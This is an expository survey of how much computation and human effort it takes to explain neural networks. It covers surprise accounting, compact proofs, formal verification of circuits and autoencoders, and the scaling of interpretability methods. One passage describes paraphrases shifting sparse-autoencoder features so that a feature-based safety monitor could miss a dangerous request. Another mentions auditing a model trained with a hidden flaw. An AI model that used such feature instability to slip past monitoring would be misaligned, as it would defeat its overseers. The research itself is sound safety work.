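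ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a network. A result with a 1 in 2ᵏ chance counts as k bits of surprise. The total includes the surprise of the results that the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC considers its understanding complete if this total does not exceed the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

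For the network with 10 weights, the count is as follows:

| Fact used in the explanation | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four harmless regions | 4 |
| The near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains about the accuracy, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of selection, since it probably had to make the coefficients almost equal. ARC judged this figure rather than measuring it, so the test is less exact than the arithmetic makes it seem.

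Checking every region separately soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. It would also fail surprise accounting, because the checks would add up to far more bits than the weights contain. For the network with 32 weights, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The network with 432 weights has too many regions for this approach. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One holds the largest number read before the latest one, and another holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. After the network reads 1, 3, 2 and 5, these neurons hold about 3 and 2. The other three of the five compare the latest number with the largest of various sets of earlier ones.

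Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections and are harder to separate. The descriptions are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons become more complex. Outside researchers have since found simple formulas that closely match some hidden activations, but a formula fitted to activations doesn't explain how the weights produce them.

Using what it had learned, ARC built a network by hand that does the same task with 99% accuracy, better than the trained network, though it has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16. So the researchers understand a good way to do the task but still can't predict how well the trained network does it. ARC would consider matching sampling on the trained network a major breakthrough.

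These networks take very little computation to train. One run of the network with 432 weights needs about 3,000 multiplications, so training it on 100 million examples would take about a trillion operations, which a laptop can do in minutes. Several researchers have spent much longer than that trying to explain it, without success. Their hours of work don't measure how much computation an explanation requires, because there might be an efficient algorithm that nobody has found. But their failure does show that people can't yet do by hand what ARC hopes to automate, even for a network about 400 million times smaller than GPT-3.

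### Turning understanding into shorter proofs

A proof tests an explanation more strictly than an estimate does, because it must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether understanding a network makes it possible to prove its accuracy with less computation. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no perceptron layers, to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were correct on 99.92% of all possible lists.

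The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, so in a list containing both 20 and 21, the head gives 21 about 3.4 times as much attention as 20.

Each proof combines a general theorem with a program that uses a network's weights to calculate a minimum accuracy. The researchers measured the length of a proof by how much computation the program needs. They created 102 proof strategies, including these:

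| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | About 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheaper approximation of the attention | About 2 million | 31.6% |

The second strategy uses the fact that the network's output is the sum of contributions from a few separate paths. It checks lists that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. By a theorem, the network must also be right on a more varied list if it is right on every simpler list of the same length that has the same largest and last numbers and uses only numbers from the varied list.

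The third strategy uses the finding that the head gives little attention to numbers well below the largest. The program treats each of these numbers as if it had the most harmful effect that any of them could have, instead of checking them one by one. This saves computation but lowers the accuracy the program can prove, because no single number is the most harmful in every respect.

Understanding more about the network can recover some of the lost accuracy. One improvement relies on knowing that certain parts of the network hardly vary with some of their inputs. Without this improvement, the third strategy takes about the same amount of computation but proves an accuracy of only 34.9%. Gross and colleagues also found that strategies based on a simplified account of the attention proved higher accuracies for networks that fitted the account more closely.

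### Small errors that add up

Under the simplified account, attention depends only on the size of each number, which is very nearly true. The attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices, and a single pattern accounts for almost all of the result. Calculating the small remainder exactly requires multiplying the matrices, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid.

Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately and bounding the error this introduced. But the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

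In a simpler case, if 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 1. If they all had the same sign, the total would be 100. To rule that out, a proof must show why the signs differ, and there may be no short explanation when the errors have no structure. Gross and colleagues suspect this problem is common in networks with many layers.

They suggest settling for estimates that assume errors combine in a typical way, as cumulant propagation does. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, used this approach to try to estimate a similar network's accuracy instead of proving a lower bound on it. Such an estimate can be much closer to the truth than a proven bound, but it gives no guarantee if training has made the errors reinforce each other.

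*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations and cites later work on them by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). A good explanation should lead to a short proof of an accuracy close to the network's real accuracy. An explanation can do poorly on this test even if it is right about the mechanism, because it may not be enough to prove that the leftover errors cancel.

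### The cost of a proof and the cost of finding it

Running a compact proof can take far less computation than training. Each network trained on 384,000 lists. If we count calculating the gradients as two extra runs per list, training took about as much computation as 1.2 million runs. Checking all 16.8 million possible lists took more computation than training, but the second strategy in the table took about four million times less than the full check.

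The saving was even larger for longer lists. Checking every list of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The second strategy took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%.

These figures don't include the work of finding the explanation. Researchers studied one network by hand and designed the strategies around what they found. The strategies also worked on the other 150 networks and on 604 more trained on longer lists, so the effort was spread over hundreds of networks. If explanations of large models could be reused in the same way, finding them might be practical even if the first one took more work than training. But all these small networks had learned much the same mechanism. The researchers also used standard methods to understand the network before they wrote the proofs, and the proofs led to no major new insights.

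## How far explanations can be certified by formal verification

The compact proofs for small transformers relied on strategies that people had designed for one kind of network. A verifier is more general. It can take any network it can read and try to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Researchers have begun to use verifiers to certify explanations, which gives much stronger guarantees than testing on samples. So far, these guarantees cover single layers of language models and circuits in vision networks with fewer than 300,000 weights.

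### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

The XOR network with two hidden neurons computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), then outputs h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose we want to prove that the output stays above 0.8 whenever x₁ is between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.1.

The simplest method tracks the range of each neuron. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so h₁ does too, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. The output is therefore at least 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. This bound is correct but too loose, because h₁ can't be at its lowest while h₂ is at its highest.

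Better methods bound each neuron by straight lines, which preserve the connection between neurons. With s = x₁ + x₂, h₁ equals s in this region and h₂ is at most (s − 0.9)/2. The output is therefore at least s − (s − 0.9) = 0.9, which proves the property.

The lines give the exact minimum here, but they usually lose some accuracy. If a ReLU's input t can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a verifier might replace the ReLU with the band between 0.5t and 0.5t + 0.5. At t = 0 the true output is 0, but the band allows anything up to 0.5. If a neuron in the next layer adds 100 such outputs, its bound could be off by 50.

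A verifier can recover the lost accuracy by splitting the problem into two cases, one where t is positive and one where it is negative, because the ReLU is exactly linear in each. But every split can double the number of cases, so 30 uncertain neurons can produce about a billion. The most successful verifiers at present combine splitting with line-based bounds, a method called branch and bound.

No method is likely to avoid this growth in general, because deciding whether any input in a region violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that show why. Each translates a 3-SAT formula into a network whose single hidden layer has one neuron for each clause and two for each variable.

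For example, a neuron can check the clause "a or b or not c" by computing max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so the network must also reject fractions. Two neurons can do this by computing max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − ½), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes all these quantities zero satisfies the formula.

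A verifier that never splits cases can run in polynomial time, and anything it proves is true. But it is incomplete, meaning that it may fail to prove a true property, so its failure doesn't imply that a counterexample exists. A verifier that splits cases could eventually prove or refute every property, but in practice it often reaches its time limit first.

Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, gave one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property that barely holds in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

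### Certified circuits in small vision networks

Verifiers normally check one network at a time, but checking a circuit's faithfulness requires comparing it with the full network. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs.

In the XOR network, the circuit consisting of h₁ alone differs from the full network by 2h₂. The two match at (1, 0) but differ by up to 0.2 over the region around that point. A verifier could therefore certify the circuit there with a tolerance of 0.2, but not 0.1.

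This input guarantee holds the components outside the circuit at fixed values, such as zero. A patching guarantee instead keeps the input fixed and lets those components take any values they could have across a region of other inputs. To certify it, Hadad and colleagues give the full network a separate input and feed the resulting activations into the copy's components outside the circuit. The success of a circuit with this guarantee can't be due to a lucky choice of replacement value.

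The experiments covered four networks. For each network, a greedy search looked for a circuit on each of about 100 batches of three images. One version of the search checked faithfulness only on the three images. The other used α,β-CROWN to certify faithfulness on all images that differ from one of the three by a barely visible amount. The verifier then checked how many of the first version's circuits stayed faithful across those same nearby images.

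| Task | Available parts | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that stay faithful | Certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

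(A filter is a set of weights that a vision network applies at every position in an image.)

The certified circuits are only slightly larger than those from the ordinary search. But the ordinary search was a weak baseline because it never tested nearby images. A search that also looked for counterexamples near each image might have found much more robust circuits in far less time, though without a proof.

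The guarantees also allow a generous margin of error. The circuit's score for the correct class could differ from the network's by up to 2 for digits and everyday objects, and by up to 5 for traffic signs. If the other scores stay the same, a difference of 2 changes the odds of the correct class by a factor of about 7, and a difference of 5 by a factor of about 150. On the digit network, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the correct class to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up. Under this test, 73% of the ordinary circuits stayed faithful, but certified circuits were more than twice as large, at 12.0 neurons compared with 5.2.

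Wider regions make the explanations much less useful. When each pixel in the digit images could change five times as much, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. Doubling the range for the aircraft network raised the average to 7.9 of its 8 filters. Part of this growth may come from the verifier's limits, because the search keeps any component it can't prove removable within 45 seconds. But none of the small, ordinary digit circuits stayed faithful in the wider region.

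The patching guarantee gave similar results. Researchers normally accept a circuit if it stays faithful when they replace the other components with zeros or averages. Between 33% and 63% of such circuits also stayed faithful over a range of realistic replacement values. Certified circuits were about the same size as ordinary ones, but for everyday objects both kinds kept about 65 of the 72 filters, too many to explain much.

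Certifying a circuit can take more computation than training the network. The digit network has 10,479 weights. Training it for ten passes through the standard set of 60,000 images would take roughly 20 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in less than a minute. Finding one certified circuit for three images took about ten minutes on a powerful graphics processor, or about 20 seconds per neuron. At that speed, a single greedy pass through a million components would take more than seven months, and each check would be harder in a larger network.

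### Proving that a circuit is the smallest

A verifier can also help to find minimum circuits through blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal leaves the rest of the network unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues use these sets to put a lower bound on circuit size. The bound holds if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must then share a component with every blocking set. If a faithful circuit shared none, the rest of the network would contain it and so would also be faithful, which contradicts the definition of a blocking set.

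The relation also works in reverse: the smallest set that shares a member with every faithful circuit is a minimum blocking set.

To make the test monotonic, Hadad and colleagues require the input and patching guarantees to hold simultaneously, with a patching region that contains the input region. They also make the demanding assumption that a single input could produce any mixture of activations from different inputs in the region. For example, if two neurons both copy x₁, no single input can produce a mixture in which they differ.

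This approach was tested on 50 digit images by searching for blocking sets of up to three neurons. With 31 neurons, there are at most 4,991 such sets to check. In some cases the greedy circuit was the same size as the lower bound, which proves that it was the smallest possible if the assumption holds. The same search in a network with 1,000 components would involve about 167 million sets.

### Certified bounds on replacement networks

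Language models are much larger than these vision networks, but Ladner and Althoff (2026) certified some properties of replacement networks for language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied five families of open models with 124 million to 2.6 billion weights. The replacement networks were sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the activations passing from one layer to the next, and transcoders, which imitate the output of a perceptron layer.

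They first tested whether the most active features stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. For each sentence, they recorded the activations that various paraphrases produced at one chosen word and drew a box around them. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from the original 20. The table gives the overlap between the two lists, averaged across layers. Overlap is the number of features the lists share divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists combined.

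| Replacement network | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
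| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.13 means only four or five do. These are the worst cases the search found, so typical paraphrases may change the features much less. The points also need not correspond to real sentences, since most combinations of activations in the box may never occur. However, a better search might find points with even less overlap.

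Ladner and Althoff give an example of why this could matter for safety. For a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment, four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. Within the box for one-word changes, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", they found a point where all four were outside the top eight. If a real prompt produced those activations, someone monitoring requests through these features could miss a dangerous request.

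A change in features doesn't prove that the replacement network is wrong, because the model's own computation may have changed. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed on 21% of the one-word paraphrases. A bad replacement network that always activated the same features would also pass the test with perfect overlap, but its features would provide no information about the model.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the replacement network's error, the largest difference between any of its outputs and the value it should reproduce. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on this error within the box, and a verifier proves an upper bound. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the upper bound was typically below 1, and GPT-2's own activations also changed by that much within the box. This upper bound grew in later layers. Loose bounds can't fully explain the growth, because the search also found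 larger errors there.

They then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 with a loss function that penalizes the size of the certified error region. This lowered the typical certified error by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which shortens each explanation. However, the autoencoder became slightly less accurate on the original sentences.

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the median certified error at layer 6 was still about 50. The verifier could guarantee that a feature would stay in the top 20 throughout the box for only two or three of the 20 most active features, though more may stay there in practice. A feature is guaranteed a place if fewer than 20 others could ever exceed its lowest possible value. Ladner and Althoff attribute much of this weakness to the instability of GPT-2, which retraining the autoencoder can't fix.

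Ladner and Althoff point out that even a certified replacement network might fail to represent an unsafe concept if it has too few features. The guarantee limits the numerical error but doesn't establish that the features' labels are right or that every relevant concept has a feature.

### Why the guarantees stop at one layer

Each of these certificates covers a single layer and a box the researchers drew around the activations of paraphrases they tried. Another paraphrase could produce activations outside the box. To cover every sentence in a chosen set, a verifier would have to start from all possible inputs and follow them through the whole model.

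Ladner and Althoff report that verifiers can't yet do this usefully, because the bounds become too loose. A verifier usually calculates a wider range for a layer's outputs than the true one, then uses that range as the input region for the next layer. A wider input region leaves more neurons uncertain, so the next bound is looser still. If every layer doubled the region's width, the region would be about 4,000 times as wide after GPT-2's 12 layers and 10³⁰ times as wide after 100 layers.

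Their experiments show that the bounds can loosen quickly even within one layer. When they allowed every activation at layer 6 of GPT-2 to vary by 0.01, the median certified error of the original autoencoder was 11. At 0.1, it was 320. Llama's autoencoder activates only 32 of its 131,072 features at a time, but after a one-word change, the verifier could not determine whether about 5,300 features would be active. When the whole sentence was rephrased, it could not determine this for nearly all the features.

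Ladner and Althoff propose to certify a model one block at a time, where a block is an attention layer and the perceptron layer after it. Each block would have an input box, and the verifier would prove that the block's outputs fit inside the next block's box. If every block passed, the guarantees would combine into one for the whole model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they can currently handle are about five times too small. Enlarging them would loosen the error bounds again, so they suggest retraining parts of the model to make it more stable.

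### How large a network verifiers can handle

Thirteen verifiers took part in the latest competition, in 2026, which tested only their ability to check a network, not to search for an explanation. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%) by finding either a proof or a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with the AI tool Claude Code, so writing a good verifier now takes much less human effort than it did. But Vibecheck uses largely the same techniques as the other leading tools, including line-based bounds and splitting.

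Most of the networks were small or had few inputs that could vary. The winner settled 20 of 21 problems about image generators with 500,000 to 68 million weights, but only five numbers controlled each image. On two image classifiers with up to 3.8 million weights and 3,072 input values, it settled 80% of the problems within 100 seconds each. The competition's vision transformers had only about 70,000 weights because their designers kept them shallow and narrow so that they could be verified.

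Companies rarely disclose the sizes of their frontier models. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and has 175 billion weights. Current frontier models are probably larger, so GPT-3 is a conservative comparison.

| Source | Network | What the verifier proved | GPT-3 has more weights by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | Traffic-sign classifier, 270,000 weights | A circuit matches the network near three images | 640,000 |
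| Ladner and colleagues | Image classifier, 3.8 million weights | The answer stays the same near one image | 46,000 |
| Ladner and Althoff | Llama's autoencoder, 540 million weights | The error is limited near one set of activations | 330 |

The last row understates the gap. An autoencoder is supposed to reproduce its own input, so the verifier doesn't have to analyze the language model. The autoencoder also has only one hidden layer, for which Ladner and Althoff's method takes time proportional to the number of features times the square of the number of activations. That is feasible even for very wide networks, so the main obstacle is depth rather than the number of weights.

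Developers could train networks to be easier to verify, but this has so far reduced their accuracy. One of the competition's benchmarks uses image classifiers trained for this purpose. The standard version classified 83.5% of images of everyday objects correctly when the guarantee had to hold for changes of up to 2 of 255 brightness levels in each pixel, but only 57.2% when it had to hold for changes of up to 8. Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% on the same images.

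Even for these networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each. Widening the network for the 2-level guarantee raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but it also raised the share of unsettled cases from 6.6% to 14.3% and lowered the share of images with a proven correct answer from 66% to 60%.

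## How the cost of interpretation grows with model size in practice

Most researchers who study language models search for circuits with heuristics, train replacement networks and examine the results by hand, without seeking the guarantees of formal verification. Finding the parts of a model responsible for one behavior this way can take a tiny share of the computation needed for training, and that share shrinks as models grow. Explaining everything a large model does may take more computation than training it, as well as a great deal of human work.

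Training compute is the natural baseline for comparison, and it grows quickly with model size. Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Training takes about six, because calculating the gradients takes roughly twice as much compute as running the model. A common rule is to increase the amount of training text in proportion to the number of weights, so doubling the weights quadruples the training compute. If an interpretation method needs only twice as much compute for the larger model, its compute falls relative to that of training.

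### Searching for one circuit

ACDC, an automated method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests a model's connections one at a time, so it needs about E × M runs for E connections and M prompts. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a perceptron layer, which makes 156 components and about 11,300 possible connections from earlier components to later ones. A search with 100 prompts therefore takes about 1.1 million runs.

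Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the change patching would make to each activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that activation. If patching would raise an activation from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient methods take two forward runs and one backward pass per prompt. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward runs, so 100 prompts take the equivalent of 400 forward runs instead of 1.1 million.

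Yin and colleagues propose a third method, CircuitLasso, which runs the model once per prompt and records the activations. It then predicts each activation from earlier ones by linear regression, with a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the circuit's connections. If the researcher records d activations at each of L places in the model, the regression takes time proportional to

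M · L(L − 1) · d² / (2√ε),

where a smaller ε demands a fit closer to the best possible one.

We can compare how these computing requirements grow by doubling both the number of layers and the width of each layer, while keeping the prompts and the size of each attention head the same. The model then has eight times as many weights, four times as many components and 16 times as many connections.

| Task | Computation | Growth when depth and width double |
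|---|---|---|
| Test one connection at a time | E × M runs | 128-fold |
| Estimate effects from gradients | About 4 × M runs | 8-fold |
| Fit the regression in CircuitLasso | M · L(L − 1) · d² / (2√ε) | 16-fold |
| Train the model | 6 × weights × training tokens | 64-fold |

GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, with about 43 million connections between components, and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Testing every connection on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each would take almost a tenth of the computation used to train the model. Using gradients to estimate the results for the same prompts would take about a hundred-millionth of the training computation.

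Yin and colleagues timed three methods on 17 small transformers with known circuits. CircuitLasso was the fastest, taking 16.3 seconds on average, compared with 33.7 for edge attribution patching and 49.1 for a more accurate version of it. CircuitLasso's circuits had 3.2 wrong or missing connections on average, compared with 3.6 for edge attribution patching and 3.0 for the more accurate version. CircuitLasso's speed advantage depends on prompt length, however. By Yin and colleagues' formula, with ε at 0.01 and two places recorded per layer, it is guaranteed to be faster on prompts longer than about 9 tokens for a model with 32 layers and about 27 tokens for one with 96.

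Regression also finds correlations that the model may not use. In GPT-2, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suspect that the two often occur together in the data.

They also timed a practical task on larger models, comparing CircuitLasso with SHIFT, a method based on patching. A classifier had learned to guess people's professions from their biographies partly by relying on gender. The researchers ranked the features that influenced its decision, picked out the gender-related ones by hand, and removed them.

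| Model | CircuitLasso | SHIFT | Features selected (CircuitLasso / SHIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 37 s | 258 s | 41 / 49 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 47 s | 371 s | 55 / 65 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 107 s | 908 s | 59 / 71 |

The largest model has about 130 times as many weights as the smallest, but computing time only about tripled, and the number of features rose by less than 50%. These times exclude the manual inspection and the training of the sparse autoencoders that supplied the features. The task concerned a single decision, so most of what the models had learned was irrelevant to it.

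Searching for connections among all the features would be much harder. If two layers each have a million features, the regression for that pair alone has about a trillion possible coefficients, about six times the number of weights in GPT-3.

### Training networks to read a network

The best public record of how much computation replacement networks require is *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 models, covering three places in every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights. Together the autoencoders have more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. Training them took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. *Gemma Scope* reports that this was about 15% of the computation used to train the 9-billion-weight model, excluding the computation used by a larger model to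 generate some of the smaller model's training targets.

The autoencoders have far more weights in total than the model, but each was trained on only 4 to 16 billion tokens, while the model was trained on about 8 trillion. The 15% also covered about five versions of each autoencoder, which differ only in how many features are active at a time. Counting all versions, Lieberum and colleagues released over 2,000 autoencoders. Training one version of each might have taken around 3%.

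If the autoencoders kept the same number of features per layer and trained on the same number of tokens, this share would fall as models grew. Doubling a model's depth and width would require four times as much compute to train a set of autoencoders and 64 times as much to train the model. But a fixed number of features may explain less of a model as it grows.

Google DeepMind's larger successor project, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers models with up to 27 billion weights. It involved training over a trillion weights and storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much data as before. The announcement doesn't include the project's compute as a share of training compute, so it can't be compared with the earlier 15%.

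Following a computation across layers takes additional resources. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer, so the number of connections to train grows with the square of the number of layers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used software that skips inactive features, so the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, though the number of weights to store still grew with the square. They trained these transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights.

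### How much error remains

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what extra computation buys at a single layer of GPT-4. They scored each autoencoder by its squared error in reproducing the layer's activations, divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect autoencoder would score 0, and a useless one would score 1. The best score for a given amount of computation followed the formula

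error = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084),

where C is the computation used to train the autoencoder as a fraction of that used to train GPT-4.

| Computation as a share of GPT-4's training | Error |
|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.41 |
| One ten-millionth | 0.31 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.24 |
| All of it (extrapolated) | 0.15 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.09 |

The exponent is so small that halving the part of the error above 9% takes about 3,800 times as much computation. If the formula held that far, an autoencoder trained with as much computation as GPT-4 would still have an error of 15% at this one layer. That is a long extrapolation, and a better method could change the curve. The last 9% of the error may be noise that needs no explanation, or structure that autoencoders of this kind can't represent.

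A modest error in the activations can make a model's predictions much worse. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation. A common measure compares this decline with the decline from setting the whole layer to zero, and by that measure the autoencoder scores 98.2%. The score is misleading because zeroing the layer harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well.

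More features would help, but the computation needed grows faster than the number of features. The number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder on GPT-4 grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Since the work per token also grows with the number of features, 100 times as many features would take about 2,000 times as much computation. Gao and colleagues expect the number of tokens to grow faster eventually, because each feature needs enough examples to learn from. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or even trillions of features.

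Gao and colleagues also found, in a series of models built like GPT-4, that larger models need more features to reach the same error, and that adding features reduces the error more slowly in them. This is the most direct evidence that complete explanations get harder as models grow.

In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. It similarly concluded that finding the full set with its methods at the time would take vastly more computation than training the model had. This is compatible with Google DeepMind's 15% figure, because that computation produced a useful but incomplete set of features.

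### Hours of human work

To explain how a model reaches an answer, we need to know how its features interact as well as what they are. Ameisen and colleagues use replacement networks to draw attribution graphs, which show how the features active on a prompt contribute to one another and to one output token. A computer draws the graph, but a person has to group related features, work out what each group does, and test the explanation by changing features in the original model.

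In 2025, Anthropic reported that interpreting an attribution graph took a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. Its researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes three hours whether or not it succeeds, researchers spend an average of about 12 hours for each success.

Each graph covers a single token. Explaining every token of a 500-token answer at three hours each would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. This estimate is somewhat high, since neighboring tokens often depend on the same mechanisms. But modern models may write thousands of tokens while reasoning about a single question, and the graphs leave out some of the computation. For example, they show which tokens each attention head attends to but don't explain why.

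These figures come from a few models and prompts that the researchers chose. They don't show whether a given prompt takes longer to explain in a larger model. A more capable model might use a cleaner mechanism for a simple task, or it might draw on more knowledge and produce a more complicated graph.

### Analysis by AI

AI models have taken over much of the labeling of features. Google DeepMind used both human raters and language models to assess the first Gemma Scope autoencoders. For the second set, McDougall and colleagues used an automated system. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and passages that don't, then writes an explanation of the difference. The system then tests whether a model given the explanation can pick out the activating passages from a shuffled list.

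Labeling features is cheap enough to do on a large scale. Researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At the lower price, a billion labels would cost about $870,000 and a trillion about $870 million. Labeling alone is therefore unlikely to make a full explanation unaffordable.

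A feature's label can score well and still be inaccurate, because some scoring methods give little weight to false alarms. For example, Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every use of "stop" can get a high score. The problem gets worse in larger autoencoders, whose features are more specific, and checking for false alarms with a strong language model takes a lot of compute. Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active, not how the model uses it.

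AI agents can also carry out whole investigations. In 2025, Anthropic tested agents on a model it had trained to have a hidden flaw. The agents could question the model and inspect its features. A single agent found the underlying problem 13% of the time, and combining many agents' findings raised this to 42%. More computation can replace some human effort, though the agents were looking for one planted flaw and did not have to explain the rest of the model.

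Agents have become far more capable since then, but their analyses still need checking. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still discusses guardrails for automated interpretability and ways of combining it with human analysis. Evidence on the resources required is strongest for labeling and much weaker for the harder job of turning an attribution graph into a correct account, so the 2025 figure of a few hours per prompt may be badly out of date.

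### Models built to be readable

Developers could instead use more compute during training to make models easier to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in these sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

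One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark. A person can follow every step the sparse model takes to do this. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the quotation.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers also couldn't yet keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and readability, so the extra computation may not always be necessary. But at the current ratio, a sparse model would be about as capable as an ordinary one trained with 1% of the computation or less.

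For most purposes, a sparse model is a worse tradeoff than a replacement network. Inserting the autoencoder at one layer set GPT-4 back by the equivalent of 90% of its training, but users can keep running the original model and use the autoencoder only for analysis. The penalty of a sparse model applies every time anyone uses it. Its advantage is that its circuits belong to the model itself, so researchers don't have to wonder whether a replacement works in the same way. The OpenAI researchers also tried to explain an existing ordinary model by linking a sparse one to it, but the results are only preliminary.

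### One behavior or everything

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Whether the computation needed to close that gap also grows depends on what one wants explained.

| Quantity | Growth compared with training compute |
|---|---|
| Gradient search for one behavior | Slower |
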